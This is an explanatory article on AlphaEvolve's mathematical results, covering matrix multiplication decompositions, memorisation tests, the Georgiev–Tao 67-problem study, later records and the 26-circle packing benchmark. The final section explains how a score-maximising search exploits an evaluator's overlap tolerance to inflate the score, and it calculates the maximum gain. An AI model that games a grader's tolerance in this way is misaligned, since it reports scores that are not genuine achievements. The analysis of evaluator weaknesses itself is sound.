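### The search for shorter decompositions

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for decompositions. The initial program used gradient descent, a standard numerical technique. It filled a decomposition with random numbers, measured how far the result was from the correct tensor, and gradually adjusted the numbers to reduce the error.

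The evaluator ran each candidate program on a selection of matrix sizes, from several random starting points. It scored each program by the smallest number of terms it reached for each size and by how many starting points led to that number. Gradient descent normally gives only approximate answers, so the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the decomposition was exact. The prompt also included a request for programs that produce numbers close to these values.

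The white paper shows one sequence of 15 changes to the program. They include adding random noise to the decomposition, penalising numbers far from integers and half-integers, and replacing the optimiser, Adam, with its variant AdamW. Another change, labelled "hallucination loss" in the code, replaces some of the numbers at random to encourage exploration. Most of these are familiar machine learning techniques in a new combination. The starting program in this example already used complex numbers, so people had chosen to allow them before the search began.

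For 14 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that uses fewer multiplications than the best previously known. The largest reductions were from 66 to 63 for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, and from 93 to 90 for 4 × 5 times 5 × 6. It only matched the best-known counts for 3 × 3 matrices (23) and 5 × 5 matrices (93). Most of the results, including the one for 4 × 4, started from a simple program, but for some sizes the team got better results by adding their own ideas.

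The form of the search is good evidence that the model did not reproduce a finished answer from memory. If it had, the program would have to contain 2,304 numbers, because a 48-term decomposition for 4 × 4 matrices has three sets of 16 numbers per term. The printed changes contain no such list, and the program starts from random numbers. The model probably did remember many of the optimisation techniques it used.

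### The ablations

The team tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication, with three runs of each:

| Variant | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the same initial program |
| No context | The prompt left out information about the problem |
| No meta prompts | The language model wrote none of its own instructions |
| No full-file evolution | The system could change only the loss function, which measures the error |
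| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture |

All five did worse than the full system. The team also tried the first two on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and again the full system did better. The published curves for matrix multiplication average the results over all the matrix sizes, so they do not show which variants, if any, still reached 48 multiplications.

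The variant without evolution is plain sampling. Its lower scores show that the models could not write the best program from the problem alone, and that feedback from earlier attempts helped. The comparison between models is harder to interpret, because a stronger model may reason better but has also memorised more, and its advantage could come from either.

### Why 48 was new

Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that also multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. In May 2025, a post on MaplePrimes, a forum for users of the algebra software Maple, worked through it. For each row i of A and each column j of B, compute

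pᵢ = −aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ − aᵢ₃aᵢ₄ and qⱼ = −b₁ⱼb₂ⱼ − b₃ⱼb₄ⱼ.

This takes 16 multiplications, two for each of the four rows and four columns. Each entry of the result is then

cᵢⱼ = pᵢ + qⱼ + (aᵢ₁ + b₂ⱼ)(aᵢ₂ + b₁ⱼ) + (aᵢ₃ + b₄ⱼ)(aᵢ₄ + b₃ⱼ),

which takes two more multiplications for each of the 16 entries, or 32. The total is 48.

The method depends on the order of multiplication not mattering. Multiplying out the first pair of brackets gives

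aᵢ₁aᵢ₂ + aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + b₂ⱼaᵢ₂ + b₂ⱼb₁ⱼ.

The quantity pᵢ cancels aᵢ₁aᵢ₂, and qⱼ cancels b₂ⱼb₁ⱼ. This leaves aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + b₂ⱼaᵢ₂, but the correct result has aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ in place of b₂ⱼaᵢ₂. These two products are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the formula fails when the entries are blocks. Strassen's products always have entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right, so they never need this swap. Winograd's method can save work only at the last stage, when the blocks have shrunk to numbers, so it doesn't lower the exponent.

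Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970, for number systems that allow division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed the divisions. Both methods have the same limitation as Winograd's.

Another exception is the 47-multiplication method that AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found in 2022. It works recursively, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted term that appears twice cancels out. With ordinary numbers the term would remain and make the result wrong.

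| Method | Year | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | Entries that commute | No |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | Any entries | Yes |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | Entries that commute, with division by 2 | No |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes, modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers, and blocks of them | Yes |

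The MaplePrimes post calls the white paper mostly careful, but objects to its statement that for 56 years nobody had achieved a rank below 49 over any field of characteristic 0. (These fields are number systems, such as the rational, real and complex numbers, in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0.) A reader could take the statement to mean that no method used fewer than 49 multiplications. As a footnote in the white paper explains, the statement is correct if "rank" has its technical meaning, because Winograd's and Waksman's methods are not decompositions of the tensor.

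The claimed improvement holds only for methods that work recursively over the complex numbers. Among these, AlphaEvolve found one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where the previous best used 49.

It is slightly uncertain whether AlphaEvolve was the first to do so. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, credit AlphaEvolve but add in a footnote that someone else had announced a "previous similar result", without explaining how similar it was. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, a page in a collection of unsolved problems, credits AlphaEvolve with the first such method over the complex numbers. If the other result met the same conditions, AlphaEvolve's would be a rediscovery. The earlier result would be evidence of memorisation only if it had appeared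 early enough to enter the Gemini models' training text.

### When two methods are the same

Two methods can look different on paper and still be the same in every way that matters. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U [(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW)] W⁻¹,

because each matrix cancels with its inverse. One can therefore take any multiplication method, apply it to U⁻¹AV and V⁻¹BW, and convert the answer back. U, V and W are fixed in advance, so the conversions use only additions and multiplications by constants, which don't count. The result is a method with different formulas but the same number of multiplications. Mathematicians treat such methods as equivalent, along with those that arise from certain exchanges of the roles of A, B and C.

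For example, let V swap the two columns of A and the two rows of B, and let U and W change nothing. Strassen's product a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) becomes a₁₂(b₂₂ − b₁₂), which is not among his seven, so the method looks new. Exchanging 1 and 2 in every index instead turns a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) into a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁), which is m₆. This exchange only permutes the seven products, so the method is unchanged. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method also has symmetries of this kind.

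Dumas and colleagues cite a theorem that every seven-multiplication method for 2 × 2 matrices is equivalent to Strassen's. A system that finds such a method will therefore arrive at an equivalent of Strassen's whether or not it memorised the published answer, so the match is not evidence of memorisation.

For larger matrices, inequivalent methods can use the same number of multiplications. One way to tell them apart is to write each term as three matrices and compute the rank of each matrix, which is the largest number of linearly independent rows it has. In Strassen's method, one term consists of three rank-2 matrices and the other six terms consist of rank-1 matrices. Changing U, V and W doesn't alter this pattern of ranks, so methods with different patterns can't be equivalent, but a shared pattern doesn't prove that two methods are equivalent.

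Equivalent methods have the same number of terms, so AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications cannot be equivalent to Strassen's with 49. Checking for equivalence matters for the sizes where AlphaEvolve only matched the best published count, such as 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices. The white paper's table compares only the counts. If AlphaEvolve's method for one of these sizes were inequivalent to every published one, that would be strong evidence that the model had not copied it, while equivalence to a published method would leave the question open.

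### AlphaTensor as a contrast

AlphaTensor learned by reinforcement learning and had no language model. It played a game that starts from the matrix multiplication tensor. Each move subtracts one term, and the goal is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. The moves that reach zero form a decomposition of the tensor, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's seven-multiplication method in this way. Its training data included no papers or textbooks, so the result cannot be memorisation. People contributed knowledge by choosing the game, the reward and the coefficients a move could use, but none of these contains the seven products.

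If AlphaEvolve had produced Strassen's method, we could not easily tell whether it had worked the method out or recalled it, because Strassen's formulas appear in many textbooks and must have appeared many times in the Gemini models' training data.

AlphaTensor provided this clear evidence, but it lacked generality. Davis wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (June 2025) that DeepMind had conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the team could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve works on many kinds of problems partly because its language models use knowledge from human text, but that knowledge also makes its rediscoveries hard to interpret.

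### Davis's doubts

Ernest Davis, who had criticised FunSearch, was more positive about AlphaEvolve. He was impressed by the range of problems and by the drop from millions of samples to thousands. The reported efficiency gains in Google's own computing also looked impressive to him, though he could not evaluate them in depth.

He doubted that the 48-multiplication method had much practical value, because it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that the method would need between 50 real multiplications (if only one of the 48 is complex) and 144 (if all are), compared with 49 for Strassen's method.

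This objection to the published formulas was fair, but Dumas and colleagues resolved it that same month. They found matrices U, V and W that turn AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients. The new version still takes 48 multiplications, and it works in any number system that allows division by 2. They did the same for the 63-multiplication method for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices.

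Davis also questioned the importance of the mathematical results. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while the proven upper bound was 868. He thought the two papers behind the earlier record of 592 were more interesting, because they developed general methods that might be useful elsewhere. But he stressed that he was not an expert and had not yet seen specialists' reactions.

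Davis's most useful criticism is that the white paper leaves out information, a problem he had also noted in the FunSearch paper. The white paper covers over 50 mathematical problems, but at the time DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve set a new record. He asked for the other statements, and for the human time, computing power and number of attempts behind each result. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and he pointed out that nobody outside the team could tell how much tuning it had needed. Georgiev and colleagues later published a broader study of 67 problems.

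Davis also objected to the word "scientific" in the white paper's title, since he saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would help science outside mathematics.

### From 48 multiplications to a usable program

A low multiplication count doesn't guarantee a fast program. The MaplePrimes post lists 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's formulas before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's, which can be reduced to 132. For most purposes, the ordinary method with well-organised memory access is still the fastest.

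Later researchers used equivalence to find more practical versions. Dumas and colleagues reorganised the additions so that the total number of operations is about 10.8 × n^2.7925 for large matrices. A further change in how the program represents the matrices reduces the factor from 10.8 to 7. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, from September 2026, gives an equivalent version that needs fewer additions because only 624 of its 2,304 coefficients are non-zero.

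Equivalent methods can also differ in accuracy, because computers round most numbers and some formulas magnify the rounding errors more than others. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a rational version designed to reduce these errors. All of these versions use 48 multiplications, so a system that scored only that count would rate them the same as the original.

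### The exponent

Theorists are more interested in the exponent ω, the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach as n × n matrices grow. AlphaEvolve's exponent of 2.792 was not a record, because other methods had already lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371. Those methods are useless in practice because they are faster only for enormous matrices.

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to help lower the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). Existing theory turns the search for a better bound into an optimisation problem. Any parameters that satisfy its constraints prove a bound, so nobody has to show that they are optimal.

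The researchers first wrote their own gradient-based program, which could handle nearly 7 million parameters. That program alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then let AlphaEvolve modify it. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best parameters its parent had found. AlphaEvolve's changes brought the total improvement to about 0.000162. The team checked the final parameters in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can't affect the bound.

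About 40 per cent of the improvement therefore came after AlphaEvolve was introduced. This is an unusually clear measure of what the system added to an expert's program, but it may overstate the contribution. Each new version continued from its parent's solution, so some of the gain could have come from extra running time rather than better code. Dupont and colleagues don't compare the result with that of running their original program for the same total time.

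On 6 October, Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, improved on this record, reaching 2.37115924 with a different optimisation procedure for the same problem. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI had already released a proof on 2 October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The proof used a different approach, based on polynomial multiplication. Several mathematicians soon reproduced or extended the result, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) adds an explicit algorithm.

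On 24 November, OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem states that ω is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can do better. OpenAI says it has formalised this result in the proof-checking language Lean, for methods that use addition, subtraction and multiplication. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2.

### Does 48 still stand?

The value of ω concerns very large matrices and does not determine the minimum number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. OpenAI's November preprint also states a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of every size, but for n = 4 this bound is only 12.

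In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed finding a 47-multiplication method over the complex numbers as an unsolved problem, and considered 48 unlikely to be the minimum.

*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) studies one of a family of 48-multiplication methods that Li, Wang and Hu derived from the rational version. It proves that any shorter method over the complex numbers must replace at least 13 of this method's 48 terms, so changing only a few terms cannot reduce the count to 47 multiplications.

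The same family contains infinitely many methods that are not equivalent to one another, which complicates any future test of memorisation. A new system that reaches 48 multiplications might produce a method inequivalent to AlphaEvolve's and still have copied it from the published family.

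## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and three coauthors, including Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, published a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best-known solution for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team got comparable results in "a day or two", often in fields outside its expertise.

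The study answers part of Ernest Davis's complaint about the AlphaEvolve white paper, because it describes every problem the team tried, including failures and brief attempts. It also allows a comparison between problems whose famous solutions were almost certainly in the language models' training data and problems that had no known solution.

### Search mode and generaliser mode

In most of the experiments, the candidate programs searched for an object instead of constructing it directly, an approach the team calls search mode. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Programs that make large, exploratory changes tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments do better later. The final object may therefore come from a chain of different programs. Mathematicians can study the object, but they often learn little from the programs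 about why it works.

The team came up with search mode, in which the model writes the search method, in response to its first experiment. In that experiment, the team asked the model directly for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Each slow call to the model produced only one candidate, so the team had the evaluator try thousands of simple transformations of every function. This forced the team's own search method on the system, and it worked poorly.

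In generaliser mode, a single program must work for every size of a problem. The evaluator runs it on many sizes and averages the scores. One example is the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. A simple arrangement on an n × n grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, which is 4,048 for n = 2025. When n is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 tiles.

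The prompt showed AlphaEvolve its own tilings of small grids and encouraged it to extend the pattern. The evaluator tested only grid sizes that were perfect squares, and AlphaEvolve found an optimal tiling for all of them. One program that produced these tilings was optimal on only some of the other sizes, which the evaluator had never tested. AlphaEvolve also had no way to prove that fewer tiles were impossible, which is the harder part of the Olympiad problem.

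### Quick guesses on famous problems

Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, writes that AlphaEvolve often proposed an optimal or nearly optimal solution almost immediately when a problem was well known enough to be in the training data. One example is the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform (its description as a combination of waves) relative to the size of the function. The ratio is largest for a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²). The team tried ten versions, giving AlphaEvolve varying amounts of background, and it proposed a Gaussian every time, at once or after one or two rounds. An ordinary optimisation program would have produced a list of numbers close to a bell curve, without the formula.

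Georgiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognised the inequality from the scoring formula. But Tao reports that it made similar guesses on problems whose answers nobody knew. One was the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the entropy, or unpredictability, of combinations of two random numbers X and Y. The task is to make the entropy of X − Y as large as possible compared with the largest of the entropies of X, Y and X + Y. AlphaEvolve began with discrete Gaussians, bell-shaped distributions on the whole numbers. These already improved slightly on published bounds, though they were not exactly optimal.

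AlphaEvolve eventually raised the best-known ratio for this problem, 1.77898, only in the eighth decimal place. In a version that also limits the entropy of X + 2Y, it raised the ratio from 1.61226 to 1.668. The shape of its solutions then helped Tao prove that the best ratio approaches 2 as X − Y is replaced by more complicated combinations, and that its distance from 2 shrinks in proportion to one over a logarithm.

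The model cannot have recalled the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. It had probably learned from its training text to try a Gaussian first on this type of problem, a method mathematicians also use. The same method would give the right answer to the Hausdorff–Young problem, even if the model remembered nothing about that inequality. A fast, correct guess is therefore weak evidence that the model recalled the particular answer.

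Problems whose answer isn't a Gaussian make a better test. For one case of the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, which relates the size of a function to the size of its derivative, the best function is a power of 1/cosh x, which is also bell-shaped but has a different formula. AlphaEvolve found the right form within two rounds for every version the team tried. A preference for Gaussians can't explain this, so it is more likely here that the model recalled the answer, although 1/cosh x may be another of its standard guesses.

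By contrast, AlphaEvolve did not find the exact constant for the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, (11 + √61)/12 or about 1.5675, although it is published. It reached only 1.5080 in search mode and 1.5 in generaliser mode, and hints from an earlier paper brought it to about 1.533. Neither Gaussians nor simple step functions are optimal for this problem. The team also used a reformulated version that the model did not seem to connect with the literature, so the published constant did not help it.

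The study doesn't report how often AlphaEvolve guesses a Gaussian when the answer is something else. Without that rate, nobody can tell how many of its correct guesses came from a tendency to guess Gaussians regardless of the problem.

### Disguising the problem

Obfuscation means restating a problem so that the model cannot easily connect it with the literature. Tao writes that the team had to obfuscate some problems "significantly" before AlphaEvolve would try anything except the known solution. How well this worked depended on which parts of the original problem were still recognizable.

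The block-stacking problem asks how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The answer, in block widths, is

½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

With four blocks the maximum overhang is 25/24 of a block's length, so the top block can be entirely past the edge. The prompt asked for a list of "positions" that would get a high score and included the scoring code, but it did not mention blocks or a table. AlphaEvolve found the correct form of the solution after one or two rounds.

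The model's written explanation turns each constraint in the code into an equation, which gives a rule for each block's position based on the average position of the blocks above it. In the next round, the model rewrote the rule using the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The explanation looks like reasoning from the code, but a model that had recognised the puzzle could have written the same thing. The disguise removed only the puzzle's words, so the code still checked the average position of the blocks above each block.

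A stronger disguise also hid the scoring code. The underlying problem was to estimate the number of primes up to x. The ratio of this number to x/log x approaches 1 as x grows, and a nineteenth-century method uses a suitable list of weights to prove lower bounds on the ratio. Good weights resemble the Möbius function, which is 1 for a product of an even number of distinct primes, −1 for a product of an odd number of distinct primes, and 0 for all other numbers above 1.

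The team told AlphaEvolve only that the hidden score was related to number theory, and asked it to guess the general form from its best attempts so far. Even with this limited information, it recognised the importance of the Möbius function, a familiar building block. But it did not produce the published weights, and its final bound of 0.938 was well below the 0.9926 that James Joseph Sylvester obtained in the nineteenth century.

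In a third experiment, the prompt asked only for 100 lists of real numbers. The evaluator turned each list into a graph and measured its proportions of edges and triangles. The hidden task was to find the fewest triangles for every proportion of edges, a problem Alexander Razborov had solved. After the team corrected a mistake in the scoring, AlphaEvolve's graphs moved steadily towards Razborov's curve during the run. This is better evidence of rediscovery than a correct guess in the first round, because the prompt gave no clue to the problem and the solution improved gradually with feedback.

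### A Kakeya construction that was already published

For a prime p, the lists of d numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo p, form a d-dimensional grid of p^d points. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The team used generaliser mode, so each program had to produce Kakeya sets for many primes.

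In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found the known optimal construction, which uses quadratic residues, the remainders that perfect squares leave modulo p. In three dimensions, it found a set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. This was a very small improvement on a construction by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote a proof of the formula, and another Google system, AlphaProof, converted it into a proof that the Lean proof checker could verify.

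The four-dimensional result seemed more important at first. AlphaEvolve found sets of size

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)),

where the last term stands for an error of at most a constant times p^(3/2). The team thought this was a noticeable improvement on the literature. They then discovered that Bukh and Chao's 2021 paper already contained essentially the same construction. After a simple change of variables, the two constructions are identical outside a three-dimensional subspace and fairly similar inside it. The subspace contains only p³ of the p⁴ points, or about 1 per cent for p = 101. AlphaEvolve's version still led to a more precise formula for the size.

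The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, but it may have been in the models' training data. In a reply to a reader, Tao said it was unclear whether AlphaEvolve had used the paper directly, found the construction independently, or started from ideas in similar literature and optimised them into nearly the same construction.

The difference inside the subspace shows that AlphaEvolve did not copy the published construction exactly, but the same difference could arise if the model recalled that construction and the search then modified it. The similarity is not strong evidence of copying, because quadratic residues also appear in the best constructions in two and three dimensions, and a successful search in four dimensions may well arrive at something similar. But Georgiev and colleagues report that many of the methods that worked in three dimensions failed in four, so going from three dimensions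 to four was not routine.

Gradual improvement over the run would be evidence that the model did not recall the construction, as it was for FunSearch, but the study does not analyse the run in this way. The episode also shows a weakness in arguing that a result is new because it beats the best known one, since even a team of specialists briefly mistook a published construction for a new one.

### Telling AlphaEvolve the target size

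Nikodym sets are related to Kakeya sets. For every point of the grid, a Nikodym set must contain the rest of some line through that point. In two dimensions, with q a perfect square, telling AlphaEvolve the published size improved its result from q² − O(q log q) to q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q). For q = 10,201, counting only leading terms and ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out of the set rises from about 94,000 to about 1,030,000.

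*New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) explains how one of these constructions works. AlphaEvolve removed a family of parallel parabolas, y = x² + s, from the grid. Each parabola contains q points, so removing √q of them makes the set q^(3/2) points smaller. Every removed point lies on a line whose other points all remain. Each remaining point lies on √q + 1 lines that have exactly one missing point.

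To repair these lines, Tao restores each missing point with probability C log q/√q, where C is a constant greater than 2. This restores only about Cq log q points. For each remaining point, the chance that all its √q + 1 lines stay incomplete is about q^(−C). Since there are at most q² such points and C is greater than 2, every one of them very likely gets a complete line.

The random repair was Tao's idea. AlphaEvolve's own version removed three quarters of the √q parabolas, and Deep Think's analysis gave a larger error term, O(q^(5/4) log q). The improved construction again had prior art that the team had not recognised. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer pointed out that it is a special case of a known construction based on unitals, which are highly regular sets of points.

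The target may have helped so much for several reasons. The expression q^(3/2) may have triggered recall of papers on unitals. It may also have been a useful clue in itself, because it suggests removing √q curves with q points each. Or the target may simply have pushed the model beyond small variations on its first idea. The team didn't run the experiments that would separate these explanations, such as telling the model only that much smaller sets exist, or giving it a false target.

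The better sets were already in the literature, but AlphaEvolve did not produce them until it had the target. A researcher who saw only the run without the hint might have concluded that the model had not learned them. That conclusion would have been wrong if the hint worked by prompting recall.

The three-dimensional problem led to a new theorem, though AlphaEvolve did not find the final construction. AlphaEvolve suggested removing several curved surfaces, which would save about 8q² points. Deep Think generalised the idea and estimated a saving of 2q² log q. The researchers then realised that removing points at random gives the same saving, which is also easier to prove. Tao combined the two ideas by removing random quadratic surfaces and restoring some points, which raised the coefficient of q² log q from 2 to about 2.44. He wrote the proof himself but calls the AI output "instrumental"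 in finding it.

### Models, cost and expert advice

The team compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The test problem was to find a non-negative function whose autocorrelation, meaning the function combined with a shifted, reversed copy of itself, has the lowest possible peak. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall. The team beat the published bound for a few dollars by using the cheaper model over many runs.

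On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. As in the white paper's comparison of models, the strong model may have done better because it reasons better or because it has memorised more of the literature. Sometimes a mixture of the two beat the strong model alone, possibly because the cheap model's suggestions added variety. Running more searches in parallel found good solutions sooner but used more model calls in total.

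Expert advice usually made a large difference. In one problem, the aim is to find the longest sequence of 1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2 inclusive. The maximum length is 1,160. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed, and 380 when the team suggested a multiplicative pattern, in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at positions m and n if m and n share no factors.

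Another problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the published score of 2.6571 until the team added code for a classical construction, the Singer difference set, to the prompt. It then reached 2.6390, so in this case the main building block clearly came from the users.

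### Failures and suitable problems

AlphaEvolve also missed some published solutions. In a problem that compares the number of sums and differences of a set of whole numbers, a known high-dimensional construction gives a bound of 1.2715. AlphaEvolve reached about 1.21 after a few hours without hints. This result and the one for the sequence of 1s and −1s show that a model trained on mathematical literature does not necessarily reproduce a published answer.

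On famous open conjectures, AlphaEvolve usually found the examples that mathematicians already believed to be optimal, but disproved none of the conjectures. Tao notes that the conjectures may be true. AlphaEvolve may also have tried only the obvious constructions, which earlier researchers had probably tested without publishing their failures.

AlphaEvolve's results did reveal a mistake by the team on a less famous question, about inequalities between the roots of a polynomial and the roots of its derivative. The researchers thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made such an inequality true. When they used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, it ruled out fewer than they expected. They had overlooked a consequence of requiring the roots to sum to zero. For example, five roots that are each 1 or −1 cannot sum to zero. The team turned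 the observation into two new conjectures, which another mathematician, Tang, has since proved. This is good evidence against memorisation, because the result contradicted what the researchers believed and Tao knew of no earlier statement of it.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but nobody had spent enough time looking for. It works well when small improvements raise the score smoothly and when one run can cover many related problems. They consider it unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea. Tao adds that it did well on problems with algebraic structure but struggled in analytic number theory, even with expert hints.

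### The records since then

Researchers have already beaten many of AlphaEvolve's records. Several of the new values come from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the site and its results up to May 2026.

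| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Later value | Source of later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 604 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Lowest peak of an autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.5032 | 1.50286 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| The same, with negative values allowed (lower is better) | 1.4557 | 1.4523 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Flatness of an autocorrelation (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | *ImprovEvolve* |
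| Differences that cover 1 to n (lower is better) | 2.6390 | No improvement by May 2026 | Bianchi and colleagues |

Some of these improvements started from AlphaEvolve's published solutions. In the flatness problem, the aim is to make an autocorrelation as close as possible to a flat-topped block. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes a system that reached 0.9512 by itself, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 0.959, both below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. The *ImprovEvolve* team broke the record only by running a program that people had edited, starting from AlphaEvolve's function. As with the cap set record, a newer system that matches these values may have used the published solutions.

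In work on the kissing number record, one group's agents posted a promising arrangement of 594 spheres that was not quite valid because some spheres overlapped. Another agent reduced the overlaps, noticed that key quantities were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution. The same approach led to 600 spheres, and a search among more general algebraic constructions then gave 604. The public record is unusually clear about what the agents took from each other, but it doesn't show what their models remembered from training.

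A new record on such a site can still fall short of the best result known in mathematics. For the prime number problem, Bianchi and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's 0.92129 as the previous best score, but acknowledge that people had found substantially better solutions. Sylvester had already reached 0.9926. The agents' 0.9949 beats both scores, but the prime number theorem already gives the exact answer, which is 1.

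Mathematicians have also improved some bounds with more traditional methods. AlphaEvolve had raised a bound on how many more differences than sums two sets of whole numbers can have, from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Two later papers used methods closer to the original human constructions and reached 1.173050 and 1.173077. In October, *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) improved the bound for the first problem the team tried, on which AlphaEvolve had done so badly before search mode existed.

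## Packing 26 circles in a square: a test problem with published answers

One of AlphaEvolve's records in 2025 was for fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles can have different sizes but must not overlap, and the goal is to maximise the sum of their radii. The problem has since become a standard test for newer systems because it is easy to state and quick to check. The best scores, and programs that reach them, are now on the web, so a system can obtain a published answer in several ways.

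### The problem and the record

A solution gives each circle a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ. Every circle must stay inside the square:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ.

For each of the 325 pairs, the centres must also be far enough apart:

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ.

A simple packing scores well. In a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, the radii sum to 2.5. A 26th circle, with radius 0.1(√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, fits in the gap between four of the others and brings the sum to 2.5414. The maximum is unknown. According to Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, proofs of optimality exist only for a few trivial cases of this problem.

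Before AlphaEvolve, the best known value was 2.634, from the mathematician Erich Friedman's online collection of packings. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276 in May 2025. In September, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reported about 2.63598. Later systems have scored almost exactly the same. *HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.63598308, and *EVODUET* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.635983. The total improvement since 2.634 is about 0.002, or less than 0.1 per cent.

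### How much a tolerance can add

Rounding errors can make two circles that touch exactly appear to overlap slightly. Many evaluators therefore ignore overlaps below a small limit, called the tolerance. Evaluators for this problem have used tolerances of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and zero. A search that maximises the score will tend to make circles overlap by as much as the tolerance allows.

The largest possible gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the evaluator lets any two circles overlap by ε, and lets any circle stick out of the square by ε. Take a valid packing whose radii sum to S and enlarge the whole picture by a factor of 1 + ε, so that it extends ε/2 beyond each side of the square. Then add ε/2 to every radius. Circles that touched before now overlap by ε, and circles that touched a side now stick out by ε, so the evaluator still accepts the packing. Its new score is

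(1 + ε)S + 26 × ε/2 = S + (13 + S)ε,

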